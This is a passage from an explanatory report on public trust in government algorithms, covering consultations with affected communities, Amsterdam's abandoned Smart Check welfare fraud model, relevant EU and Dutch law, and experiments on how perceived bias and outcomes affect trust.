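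These figures are high, but they do not show that disliking the software causes distrust. Each person answered both questions one after the other about the same program, and a program that wrongly rejects 20% more people deserves low ratings on both. Someone who already distrusts the government may dislike its software for that reason. Participants may also have wanted their answers to be consistent. They were predicting their trust in an imaginary situation, not reporting an actual loss of trust.

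The experiment does support a narrower causal claim. The researchers varied the error rate, so the errors must have caused the change in people's answers about trust when the rate rose. Lost trust correlated more strongly with errors (about 0.4) than with speed (0.2 to 0.25).

Some of the British participants also read that they could appeal to an official if the AI rejected the claim. They believed this, but it made no statistically significant difference to how willing they were to accept the AI. The press release says the information "slightly increased trust" but did little to change people's basic assessment. Preferences and trust were separate questions, so both statements could be true, but the result for preferences is the one to rely on here.

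### What people say when nobody gives them a list

Surveys can measure how much people care about speed, but only if someone thinks to ask about it. In workshops and interviews, participants can raise issues that the researchers had not considered.

Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services*, held workshops with 83 people, including families involved with child welfare agencies, agency staff and service providers. Many were uncomfortable with algorithms, and a major reason was that they already distrusted the system that would use them. A better model might therefore do little to reassure them.

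In *Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services*, a talk about the workshops, Chouldechova (2020) described a mistake a designer could easily make. Participants approved of agencies offering young mothers help such as home visits. But when the offer told a mother that mothers like her had a 1 in 5 chance of having their child removed, participants heard a threat, and 4 in 5 sounded worse. They wholly opposed any mention of a statistical tool. A designer might include the number out of honesty, to explain why the agency was offering help, but the mother reads it as a warning because the same agency can take her child.

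Brown and colleagues worked with a child welfare agency and asked about particular design choices. Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, worked independently of the agencies and asked whether agencies should use predictive models at all. They ran seven online workshops with 35 people, mostly child welfare workers and parents whom an agency had investigated. Of the 32 who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that the current models would lead to better outcomes, five agreed and eight were neutral.

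The most useful contribution was about how to interpret the data. These models typically treat earlier reports about a family as a sign of risk. One participant, who ran a private child welfare agency and had been in foster care herself, said that six past cases meant the agency had failed to help the family six times. "It's measuring the system", she said. The same number can count against either the family or the agency, and a programmer who has only the database cannot tell which reading is right. Participants proposed using the data to evaluate agencies and their staff, and building a tool to advise teachers and others who must report suspected abuse when a report is unnecessary. Some wanted models to direct help to families, but others feared that this would bring more families under surveillance.

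These workshops probably attracted people with strong views. The researchers recruited 13 participants through an organisation that trains parents as advocates, and reached few foster children or adoptees, who might see the agencies differently. The participants did not all agree. One official thought that models with the right data could reduce caseworkers' biases while larger reforms were under way.

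For *Calculated Risks*, a study of a model used by New York City's child welfare agency, Washington (2026) interviewed 12 Black parents three times each. Several said being flagged had moved them up the queue for public housing. Others, who had suffered domestic violence, said the agency's involvement had put them in more danger. The sample is too small to show how common either experience is, but a designer who judged the model only by how well it predicted maltreatment would miss both effects.

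### The New Zealand workshops

*Towards trustworthy and trusted automated decision-making in Aotearoa* (2020), a report to the government by its digital policy advisers, the Digital Council for Aotearoa New Zealand, includes the broadest range of affected people. Toi Āria, a design research unit at Massey University, held workshops with 186 people, including Māori and Pacific youth, blind people, migrant and refugee women and young people who had been in care. It did not try to make the group statistically representative of the country. Participants discussed six situations, including film recommendations, visas, surgery waiting lists and parole. They showed their views by standing on a large floor grid with trust on one axis and benefit on the other.

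They were fairly comfortable with algorithms for simple, low-risk tasks but much less comfortable with them for decisions that could change someone's life. Many had low trust in government agencies that used algorithms for such decisions. They did not idealise officials, though, and one group of young Pacific leaders preferred an algorithm to a tired doctor to decide the order of a waiting list.

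Some of the points affected people raised would be hard for designers to guess. Blind participants suspected that health professionals and disabled people mean different things by "quality of life", which matters if software uses quality of life to rank patients. Pacific youth leaders said that contacting a struggling teenager individually does not work, and that agencies should go through the family or the church. If so, a model might identify the right teenager but not help if the agency then contacted them individually.

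Whānau Ora navigators, who advocate for Māori families, pointed to missing data. "Focus on what matters to us, not what's the matter with us", a navigator said. One had asked a benefits office whether it tracked families who had come off benefits and were doing well, and learned that it did not. Software trained on such records has data on families mainly from times when something has gone wrong.

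Other points were already familiar to specialists. A participant observed that a parole model learns from who was caught and convicted, and so repeats any bias in policing. This is correct, but Anna and Kelly Pendergrast, who drafted the Council's report, acknowledge in New Public's *Can New Zealanders trust an automated government?* that academics had been writing about it for years, so a designer could have learned it by reading.

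Participants wanted the people an algorithm affects, or people with similar experience, to help design it or lead the work. The slogan for this was "Nothing about us without us". They also wanted agencies to tell them when an algorithm was in use. The American parents who objected to any mention of a statistical tool wanted nearly the opposite, at least in a letter offering help. Perhaps an agency could satisfy both groups by describing its software publicly and leaving the risk score out of the letter. But it would have to ask its own claimants, because one group's wishes are a poor guide to another's.

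We can't tell from the workshops how much designers would have missed without them, because nobody first asked the designers to write down what they expected to hear. The New Zealand project comes closest, because its research question recorded one of the researchers' assumptions. They set out to study trust, but Māori experts told them that the word has no full equivalent in the Māori language and that the issue looked different from a Māori point of view, where obligations, reciprocity and collective benefit matter more. The researchers had worked hard to hear from people whom designers usually overlook, but they had still started with the wrong question for some of them.

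## What happens when affected people are consulted?

Amsterdam took many of the precautions that the national tax office had neglected in the childcare benefits scandal. When the city built software to select welfare applications for investigation, it tested the software for bias, listed it in a public register and asked a council of benefit recipients and their advocates for advice. The council advised the city to stop, but the city altered the software and ran a trial before abandoning the project. The case is unusually well documented because Amsterdam gave its code and test results to Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom that investigated the system with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*.

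### What Smart Check was for

In Amsterdam, a caseworker checks each welfare application. If something looks wrong, investigators may ask for the applicant's bank statements, summon her to city hall or visit her home unannounced. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025, republished from MIT Technology Review) reports that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, and that the applicant may have to wait longer for her money. A missed mistake can also hurt her, because she must repay anything she was not entitled to. *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), Pulitzer Center's summary of a *Trouw* story, reports that the city aimed to keep vulnerable people out of debt rather than catch as many fraudsters as possible.

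In 2019 the city began to develop Smart Check (in Dutch, Slimme Check), which would take over the caseworker's first decision about whom to investigate. It was supposed to flag fewer people and do so more accurately. The city projected that the system would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a machine learning model that calculates a separate contribution for each characteristic and adds these up to a risk score. Unlike officials using the childcare model, staff could therefore see what had raised an applicant's score. The final version used 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. According to Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the system's entry in the government's public list of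 algorithms, one employee then checked whether the flagged application needed investigating, a second investigated it and a third decided on the benefit.

The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations, so it could also learn the investigators' prejudices. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* adds that more than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on such data is likely to flag too many ordinary cases.

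### The council's advice

The Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, advised the city on welfare and work. The Smart Check team presented the system to the council in late 2021, explaining what data it used and how it would change staff's work. Two more meetings followed. Anke van der Vliet, who had campaigned for welfare recipients since the 1970s, told journalists that the members distrusted Smart Check from the start.

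In March 2022 the council advised the city to end the project. The city's research website, openresearch.amsterdam, gives three reasons. Members thought it was discriminatory to treat characteristics such as year of birth as signs of risk. They thought it was disproportionate to process so much personal data to find a few irregularities, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. They also objected that the city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

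The city acted on the first objection and part of the second. It removed age and other variables that might lead to discrimination, and took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly. The city continued the project, which the council had no power to stop. The council members withdrew after six months of meetings.

Paul de Koning, who managed the later trial, doubted that the council would ever have approved Smart Check, because its members had strong feelings about the benefits system and feared another scandal. He may have been right, but a group with good reason to reject a project would also never approve it, so the council's consistent opposition does not show that it was unreasonable.

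### Testing and correcting the model

The city ran its first full test in May 2022, two months after the council's advice. It applied the model to recent applications, and investigators then re-examined the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. The city chose to measure bias by comparing the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

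By that measure the model was biased against foreigners. Based on Lighthouse Reports' figures, it flagged 346 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, of whom 137 were innocent, and 530 of every 1,000 applicants without Dutch citizenship, of whom 177 were innocent. Applicants without Dutch citizenship were therefore about 30% more likely to face a needless investigation. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one.

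However, 40% of the Dutch people the model flagged were innocent (137 of 346), compared with 33% of the others it flagged (177 of 530). When one group's applications need investigating more often than another's, correcting the model to make one of these measures more equal will usually make the other less equal.

The city chose to correct its model by reweighting the training data. In an invented example, the data contain 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of whom needed investigating, and 100 Western applicants, 50 of whom did. Normally each applicant counts once. A standard version of the method would count each non-Western applicant as 0.92 of a case if they needed investigating and 1.125 if they did not. For Western applicants, the weights would be 1.1 and 0.9. In the weighted data, 55% of each group would need investigating, so the model would be less likely to associate a non-Western background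 with mistakes.

Reweighting removed most of the gap between nationalities in the tests, but it widened the difference in how often a flag was wrong. It also made things worse for full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often than other people. The city had tried to correct only the nationality bias. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or only those in particular neighbourhoods. Testing every such combination quickly becomes impossible because the groups get too small.

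The tests also showed that the existing process was biased. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly investigate women than men, and Dutch people than foreigners. The city would probably not have found this out if it had taken the council's advice in March, before it had run the comparison.

### The trial and the decision to stop

From April to August 2023, the city tried Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications. This time a flag could lead to an investigation. The elected city council had learned of the system only in March. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green party councillor, felt that the city was informing the council rather than consulting it.

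Accounts of the results differ. In its own evaluation at the end of 2023, the city found that the model appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but it could not establish whether the model discriminated. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased while the share that proved justified hardly changed, which would mean that more people were investigated needlessly. The Lighthouse result is easier to check, because Lighthouse released its data and code and the city's published account contains no figures. Some doubt remains, however, because the data came from the city, which could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

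Lighthouse Reports also calculated that the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and that it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, the reverse of the first test. The city's verdict that the evidence was inconclusive may still be right. If the trial had covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, the gap would be about 22%. A model that treated men and women alike would produce a gap at least that large by chance about 15% of the time. De Koning wanted another 12 months, and a longer trial could have settled the question, but it would also have put more people through investigations.

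De Zwart formally advised the city in early November 2023 to end the project. He argued that it would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown that Smart Check was useful enough to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the member of the city's executive responsible for social affairs, stopped the project because he could not be certain that Smart Check would not discriminate. The elected council agreed with him on 17 April 2024.

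The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. It went back to having caseworkers choose whom to investigate. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, found this hard to accept, because the caseworkers were biased too. The city promised a report on their biases but has put it off several times. The Algorithm Register, last updated in September 2025, marks the system as out of use. It still contains claims, written before the trial results, that Smart Check is fairer than staff on almost all sensitive characteristics and better at choosing cases.

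### Was the council right?

The council was right that the city might not be able to rule out discrimination, since removing year of birth did not solve the problem. The objection about democratic control was also sound, because the elected council received late notice. The argument about proportion is more debatable. If 3% of applications are fraudulent, the 1,600 in the trial would have included about 48. But Smart Check screened for honest mistakes as well as fraud, and finding those early can spare people a debt.

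The council didn't need to see the code to reach these conclusions. Its members were cautious because of the childcare scandal and what they knew about how the city treated recipients. But the city needed data, beyond the council's advice, to learn which groups the model would wrongly flag and that those groups might change between a test and a trial.

Smart Check is fairly good evidence that consultation and careful testing are not always enough to make a system work. The council influenced only which characteristics the model used, and the city alone decided whether to run the trial, so the case shows little about whether involving people in design prevents harm. If the council had held a veto, there would have been no trial and nobody would have faced an investigation because of the model. The city would also have kept its biased manual process, perhaps without knowing it was biased.

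Amsterdam tested its model for a few months and stopped when it could not show that the model was fair, whereas Robodebt ran for years after officials knew that it was unreliable. It is hard to know how much credit the Participation Council deserves for Amsterdam's decision to stop. The politicians cited one of the council's reasons, but the trial results and De Zwart's advice also supported stopping.

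### What critics say about participation

Some researchers who favour giving affected people more power criticise how designers consult them. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Sloane, Moss and colleagues warn of "participation-washing", where an organisation cites consultation as evidence that its system is ethical. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. In participation as work, people label images or solve website puzzles that help train a model, often without pay or even knowing it. In consultation, designers ask for opinions but make the decisions themselves. Participation as justice depends on a long relationship in which people share power and can expect something in return.

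One complaint is that designers consult people too late. Amsterdam's team had worked on Smart Check for about two years before it presented the system to the council, and by then staff had committed their time to one solution. Van der Vliet and other advocates wanted the city to deal with what they saw as recipients' real problems: rising living costs, the need to document every change in their circumstances and the city's distrust of them. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. That would have used similar data for a purpose recipients might have welcomed, but the idea needed to be raised in 2019.

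Designers may invite comments on a system's features but not on whether to build it, as in all the projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed. In Amsterdam, the advisory council did give its opinion on the whole project, but the city took the advice that improved the model and did not follow the advice that would have ended the project. Advisory bodies probably face this second risk more often, since designers find it much easier to delete a variable than to cancel their own work.

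Payment matters because people on low incomes are least able to work unpaid. Consultants get a fee, while affected people may get a voucher or nothing. Amsterdam allows members of its current advisory council expenses up to the tax-free maximum for volunteers, roughly €200 a month. Twelve members at that rate would cost about €25,000 a year, less than the city paid Deloitte for its contract on Smart Check alone. A salary could make members dependent on the body they advise, but the same risk applies to paid consultants.

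The charge that consultation serves as cover is harder to prove, because it concerns motives. Amsterdam's staff seem to have consulted in good faith, and the city has published the council's objections in detail. But openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, which advises city employees, presents Smart Check as an example of participation and credits the council with "valuable input" on the system's design and use. It mentions that the city eventually discontinued the algorithm, but not that the council had advised doing so in 2022. An employee who read only the guidelines would think the council had helped to build Smart Check.

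In *Power to the People?* (2022), Birhane, Isaac and colleagues describe how governments and development agencies have long used participation to win consent for plans they had already made. They accept that it can do good, citing among their examples Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster that collected recordings of spoken Māori to train speech software and kept control of the recordings. But they argue that participation cannot replace democratic government or regulation, and that a community does not have a single opinion.

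Any council of welfare recipients might easily include nobody with the experience that mattered most, that of being wrongly refused. Amsterdam had about 35,000 recipients at the end of 2024, or more than 2,300 for each of 15 seats. Smart Check also screened people who were only applying, and someone whose application the city had wrongly refused would not be a recipient. Advocates can partly fill this gap, because refused applicants go to them for help.

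### Replies to the critics

Most of these criticisms concern consultation done badly, and critics usually want designers to ask earlier, pay the people they consult and give them some power. Officials such as De Koning raise a harder objection, that a council of 15 should not be able to block something that could benefit thousands. An elected government has to answer to all residents, including those who pay for welfare but do not receive it. This is a serious argument against giving an unelected panel a general veto, but a weaker defence of what Amsterdam did, because the elected councillors did not get to decide until the project was almost over either. The city could have sent them the Participation Council's advice in March 2022 and let them vote on whether to continue.

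Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, objects to holding software to a higher standard than human agents. If caseworkers discriminate against women, a model that discriminates a little less is an improvement. Nobody asked the Participation Council to approve the caseworkers. But a model applies the same bias to every application, whereas caseworkers differ and can change their minds about the person in front of them. The comparison is useful only if a city also tries to correct bias among its staff, which Amsterdam has been slow to do.

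Amsterdam has had an easier time with a route planner for people with impaired mobility. Residents with disabilities have worked on the design through an organisation that represents them, and the city intends to involve them through to the evaluation. They want the planner, and anyone who dislikes it can ignore it. Designers and users mostly have the same interests, so there is less need for a vote. Fraud software is much harder because the city wants to check people who would rather not be checked.

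### When participants write the rules

A project described in *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) shows that affected people can do more than comment on a model. The researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers take surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations that feed people. The charity's staff had to choose who would get each donation. Sending it to the nearest organisation saved volunteers time but could leave out the poorest neighbourhoods.

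Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff each built models of how they thought recipients of food donations should be chosen. Participants chose between pairs of possible recipients, considering factors such as distance, the poverty of the area and how recently each had received food. Machine learning then estimated how much weight each participant gave to each factor. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, compare it with the machine-learned model and choose the one that represented them better.

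For every new donation, each model ranked the possible recipients, and the system combined the rankings with a Borda count, a voting method that gives more points for a higher place. In a simplified example, each of the four groups has one model, and a school, a shelter and a soup kitchen could all use a donation. First place is worth two points, second place one and third place none.

| Model | First (2 points) | Second (1 point) | Third (0 points) |
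|---|---|---|---|
| Donor | School | Shelter | Soup kitchen |
| Volunteer | School | Shelter | Soup kitchen |
| Recipient organisation | Soup kitchen | Shelter | School |
| Staff | Shelter | Soup kitchen | School |

The shelter gets five points, the school four and the soup kitchen three. The shelter wins although only one model ranks it first, because no model ranks it last. The method favours choices that most people can accept. In the real project, participants decided how much each group's models should count and gave the most weight to the staff, who knew the whole operation. The staff member on duty saw the system's recommendations and still made the final choice.

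The researchers ran the finished algorithm on past donations. It would have sent more food to poorer areas than the staff had, without making volunteers travel much further. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in how the staff had been making decisions. Participants had changed the system's objective and the weight of every factor, which almost none of the projects reviewed by Delgado and colleagues allowed.

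This is good evidence that participants without technical training can shape an algorithm's central rule, but the conditions were favourable. The groups all wanted to get food to people who needed it, and no recipient faced an accusation or lost an income. The people who would eat the food were not one of the four groups, and the researchers had already decided to use an algorithm. In a fraud system, claimants and tax officials might give opposite answers about how many honest people it is acceptable to flag, and the result would then depend mainly on how many votes each side got. Voting can make that choice visible, but somebody still has to decide each group's share of the votes.

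### What the law requires

Few laws oblige a public body to consult the people affected by its software's decisions. Article 35 of the GDPR requires an organisation to assess risky uses of personal data in advance and to seek the views of the people concerned "where appropriate", which the organisation judges for itself. Some general rules on public decision-making also apply to software, such as the duty to invite comments, which Arkansas did not properly meet. The Robodebt inquiry's proposals on consultation are recommendations and do not bind the Australian government.

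Under the EU's AI Act, many systems that public authorities use to decide on welfare count as high risk. Article 27 requires public bodies and private providers of public services to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. Companies that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance must do the same. The assessment must set out which groups the system is likely to affect, the harm it could do them, the arrangements for human oversight and what the organisation will do if something goes wrong.

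Article 27 does not oblige anybody to consult affected groups. A recital, which explains the law but creates no duty, suggests that organisations could involve representatives of affected people, independent experts and civil society. The European Parliament's 2023 draft would have required most organisations to involve representatives as far as possible and allow six weeks for replies, but negotiators dropped this requirement. The assessment under Article 27 was due to become compulsory on 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone the rules for this class of high-risk system to 2 December 2027, so in December 2026 public bodies did not yet have to carry one out.

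Article 47 of the Participation Act, the main Dutch welfare law, requires each municipality to set out how it will involve people on benefits. They must be able to give advice early, on request or on their own initiative, and the municipality must give them the support and information they need. The article gives them a right to advise but not to decide. Amsterdam's Participation Council existed under this article while the city was building Smart Check. It is doubtful that a presentation two years into the project counted as early.

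The elected city council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024, two months after Groot Wassink stopped Smart Check. The official decision (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024) cites an evaluation that found the arrangement was not working properly, and does not mention Smart Check. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) set up a successor a year later, with six to 12 members appointed by the city's executive. Its remit includes projects as well as policies, so it could advise on a new algorithm. The executive must expressly weigh any advice that arrives on time, normally within six weeks of a request, but need not follow it. To give other people a turn, the rules bar former members of the old council, including those who advised against Smart Check.

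## Does an algorithm seen as unfair lose people's trust?

Amsterdam's Participation Council considered Smart Check discriminatory and distrusted it from the start, but this does not show that either view caused the other. Experiments can identify causes better than surveys because the researchers decide at random who learns that an algorithm is biased. If those people then trust it less than the others do, the information must be the reason. Most of the research consists of vignette experiments, in which participants read and rate randomly varied versions of an invented case.

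### Learning about a bias

*Assessing public value failure in government adoption of artificial intelligence*, by Schiff, Schiff and Pierson, describes an online experiment with 1,460 American adults in June 2019. About half the participants read that their local government used an algorithm to estimate a child's risk of abuse or neglect. The rest read that their local court used one to predict whether a defendant would miss the trial, which would affect whether the defendant was released without bail. About a quarter of all participants read nothing more. Each of the others also read about one failing: the algorithm was biased, officials could not see how it reached its recommendations, or it took away contact with a human official.

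Participants then rated their trust in the algorithm's decisions on a slider from −10 to 10. Those who had read about bias gave ratings 1.33 points lower, on average, than those who had read about no failing. Reading about a lack of transparency lowered trust by 0.84 points. Reading about a loss of human contact lowered it by 0.41 points, but this difference could be due to chance. Reading about bias also lowered ratings of the quality of government services by 1.58 points.

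A fall of 1.33 points on such a long scale is modest, roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. If answers are roughly bell-shaped, a person who has not read about the bias will trust the algorithm more than a person who has in about 57% of such pairs, compared with 50% if the information made no difference. But the effect was similar among conservatives and liberals, although conservatives liked the algorithms more to begin with. The fall in trust did not differ significantly between the child welfare and court cases either, though it seemed smaller in the child welfare case.

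More recent work finds a larger effect. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) asked 598 Americans about an algorithm that recommends job applicants for interview and 595 about one that recommends defendants for release on bail. Some participants read that the algorithm treated everyone equally, others that it favoured historically favoured groups, and others that it favoured groups that had historically faced discrimination. A control group read nothing about whom the algorithm favoured.

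The type of algorithm accounted for 14% of the variation in trust in the hiring experiment and 16% in the bail experiment, after allowing for the other factors in the analysis. Blunter wording may explain part of the difference from the 2019 study. Participants in these experiments were told outright that, of two people with similar qualifications or criminal records, the algorithm was more likely to choose the one from the privileged group.

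In both experiments, people trusted this discriminatory algorithm less than one they knew nothing about. In the hiring experiment, people who read that the algorithm treated everyone equally thought it fairer than the control group did and supported it more, but did not trust it significantly more. An employer may therefore lose trust if its algorithm is found to be biased, but gain little trust by announcing that it is unbiased.

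### Whom the algorithm harms

People can also disagree about which algorithms are unfair. Almost everyone in these two experiments condemned an algorithm that favoured the privileged, but they disagreed about "affirmative" algorithms, which favour groups that have suffered discrimination. In the hiring experiment, liberals rated affirmative algorithms about as highly as ones that treated everyone equally, while conservatives rated them about as badly as discriminatory ones. In the bail experiment, the clearest difference was by race, with White participants trusting the affirmative algorithm less than other participants did.

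Lima and colleagues think that people disagree because they have different ideas of who has suffered discrimination. 82% of participants named racial minorities, but only 23% named women or men as a group and 16% named people on low incomes. If an agency adjusted its software to make up for past discrimination and said so, it could gain some people's trust and lose other people's.

In *Questioning Artificial Intelligence*, Kim, Lee and Oh (2024) looked at a different kind of disagreement, between people on either side of a biased decision. They asked 604 Americans to think of a friend of another race who matched them in gender, age, education and economic status. The participants then read nine scenarios in which an automated system treated either them or their friend worse, such as a banking website offering one of them a loan at a higher interest rate. Half the participants, chosen at random,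 read that they themselves had lost out each time, and the other half read that their friend had.

The table gives their average trust in the systems, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | The friend lost out | The participant lost out |
|---|---|---|
| White participants | 2.57 | 2.84 |
| Participants of colour | 2.89 | 2.49 |

Participants of colour trusted a system less when it treated them worse than their friend. White participants trusted a system slightly more when it put them at a disadvantage than when it did so to a friend of colour, which self-interest would not explain. They also found the friend's loss more questionable than their own and more likely to happen in everyday life. They may have taken the friend's loss as a sign of racial discrimination and their own as a glitch. The scenarios did not give race as the reason for the difference, so participants had to judge for themselves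 whether it was.

This experiment cannot show how much discrimination lowers trust, because nobody read about a system that treated the two friends alike. All four averages are well below the middle of the scale. The sample also included only 162 people of colour, whom the researchers analysed as one group. But the results suggest that two people can draw different conclusions about a system from the same outcome, depending on what they have seen happen to people like them.

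### Getting what one wanted

Whether a decision goes in a person's favour (outcome favourability) also affects how fair they think it is. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Wang, Harper and Zhu, 2020) compared this effect with that of learning about a bias, using answers from 579 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Some workers there hold a "Masters" qualification, which gives them access to better-paid work. The researchers told participants that Amazon was trying out a new algorithm to award this qualification.

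Each participant read how often the algorithm made mistakes about different groups. The biased version misjudged 10.7% of women and 2.6% of men, and 0.7% of White workers and 6.7% of Native American workers. In the unbiased version, the error rate was between 6% and 7% for every group. Participants then submitted their worker ID, supposedly so that the algorithm could check their record, and were told whether they had passed or failed. The researchers had decided these results at random.

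Participants answered six questions about the fairness of the process on seven-point scales. Those who failed rated it 1.03 points lower than those who passed (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25). Those who read that it was biased against whole groups rated it 0.40 points lower than those who read that it was not (0.18 to 0.62). Failing therefore lowered ratings about two and a half times as much as reading about the bias.

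Some of those who failed may have thought the algorithm had made a mistake about them, which would be a good reason to call it unfair. But even people who had expected to fail rated it as less fair when they failed. The way the company developed the algorithm explained less than 1% of the variation in fairness ratings, counting who built it, whether it used machine learning, how openly the company described it and whether staff reviewed its decisions. But when the algorithm was biased, people judged it more harshly if an outside firm had built it than if the company's own staff had.

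Wang and colleagues did not ask about trust, but Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025) did in *AI Resource Allocation*, a study of 929 Germans who roughly matched the population in age, gender and education. Participants stated their preferences in four invented cases, in which an AI allocated work tasks, working hours, garden plots and kindergarten places. Each participant got their preferred option in two of the four cases, chosen at random.

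People trusted the AI more, and thought it fairer, when it had given them what they wanted. They also rated the procedure as fairer, although it was the same when they lost. The Bayes factor for the effect on trust was about 10 to the power of 155. This compares how well the data fit a model with the effect and a model without it. It is extremely strong evidence that the effect exists, but it does not measure how many points a good result added to the trust rating. Participants also knew that they would not really get a garden or lose a kindergarten place.

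Kim and colleagues mention earlier research that found little or no effect of a favourable result on perceived fairness, and the White participants in their own experiment trusted systems more when they lost out. Still, a biased system can probably lose trust through its unfavourable results, even if nobody publishes its error rates. Suppose software refuses 50% of women and 20% of men. If each refusal lowers a person's fairness rating by 1.03 points, women will rate the software about 0.3 points less fair than men do on average, even if nobody knows that the refusal rates differ. Esch and colleagues worry that groups who often lose may then avoid AI systems that could help them.

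### Asking users whether a system is fair

Outcome favourability can mislead an agency that surveys its users to check whether its software is fair. Suppose two programs screen applicants for flats, an unbiased one that refuses 60% of them and a biased one that refuses 10%. Based on the figures from the Mechanical Turk experiment, refusals would lower the unbiased program's average rating by 0.6 × 1.03 = 0.62 points. The biased program's rating would fall by 0.40 points for bias and 0.1 × 1.03 = 0.10 points for refusals, a total of 0.50, so it would look fairer.

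If the two effects add up, the biased program is rated higher whenever its refusal rate is at least 39 percentage points lower. The calculation also assumes that applicants know about the bias. A Massachusetts landlord turned down Mary Louis because of her SafeRent score, and she saw only her own refusal. If no applicants know about the bias, the biased program's rating drops by only 0.10 points.

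Averages also hide harm to a small group. In the earlier example of 10,000 welfare claimants, the fraud software flags 610 people, 490 of them honest. If being flagged lowers a person's rating as much as failing the qualification did, the average rating among all claimants falls by 0.06 points on a seven-point scale. Few surveys would detect such a small change. A bank that surveys only its borrowers would not hear from anyone it had refused.

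Wang and colleagues warn that anyone who uses feedback to judge fairness must allow for whether the people giving it got a favourable outcome. An agency could do this by comparing people who got the same result. If refused women think the process much less fair than refused men do, the result alone cannot explain the difference. Ignoring people who were refused would be a mistake, since they include everyone the software refused wrongly. But an agency has to look at their cases to find the errors, because someone who is only disappointed can give the same rating as someone wrongly refused.

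### Equal error rates that look unequal

People may interpret an agency's published error rates differently from a statistician. *How Gender and Type of Algorithmic Group Discrimination Influence Ratings* (Utz, 2024) reports two online experiments about a bank that uses an algorithm to decide on loans. Participants saw what share of people in each group had mistakenly been given a loan they could not repay. In one version of the first experiment, with 594 people, this share was 10.8% for men and 6.2% for women, so the algorithm was more lenient towards men. In another version, the two shares were almost identical.

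Many participants misread the figures. Of those who saw the version that favoured men, 47% correctly said so, while 29% thought it favoured women. Of those who saw nearly identical figures, only 30% answered that the algorithm treated all groups equally. The measure is confusing because a higher error rate sounds bad for a group, but here it means that the bank was more generous to that group. In the second experiment, with 399 people, Utz widened the gap and asked a clearer question, and 77% recognised that the algorithm favoured men.

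Participants also rated how far they agreed that the algorithm disadvantaged certain groups, from 1 to 7. In the second experiment, they noticed the bias, rating the biased version 5.26 and the unbiased one 4.42, but on average they still leaned towards calling the unbiased version discriminatory. Women gave the unbiased version higher ratings than men did, with averages of 5.00 and 4.49 in the first experiment and 4.65 and 4.20 in the second. The difference in the second experiment could have been due to chance when all participants were counted, but it was clear among those who had understood the figures.

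These women may have had good reason to doubt the bank's figures. Participants had read that the algorithm used information about race and marital status, and equal figures for men and women do not rule out bias against other groups. The figures also covered only loans that the bank should have refused. An algorithm can pass one statistical test of fairness and fail another. It could wrongly approve men and women equally often and still turn down 300 of every 1,000 women who would have repaid, but only 100 of every 1,000 such men. Applicants would probably care more about wrongful refusals, but the bank in the experiment did not publish figures on those.

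People who thought an algorithm was discriminatory did not always reject it. Utz asked participants to rate, again from 1 to 7, how acceptable it was for the algorithm to make these decisions. In the second experiment, the biased version scored 3.37 and the unbiased version 3.59, a difference that could be due to chance. Among participants who had understood the figures, the scores were 3.18 and 3.62, a statistically significant difference. Most people seem to have had a general view of whether software should decide on loans, and the bias changed it only a little.

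### Would an official be any fairer?

People who think an algorithm is unfair may think a human official is even less fair. In *Implications of AI (Un-)Fairness in Higher Education Admissions*, Marcinkowski, Kieslich and colleagues (2020) surveyed 304 students at a large German university about who should decide on admissions. The students rated software as fairer than human decision-makers, both in how it reached decisions and in the decisions themselves.

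The researchers also asked how students would react to such a system. Students who thought its procedure or results unfair were more inclined to protest against it, and those who thought its procedure unfair were also more inclined to withdraw. These are correlations from a single survey, so a general dislike of software could explain all the answers. The survey also covered the university's reputation, which is a judgement of the institution rather than its software.

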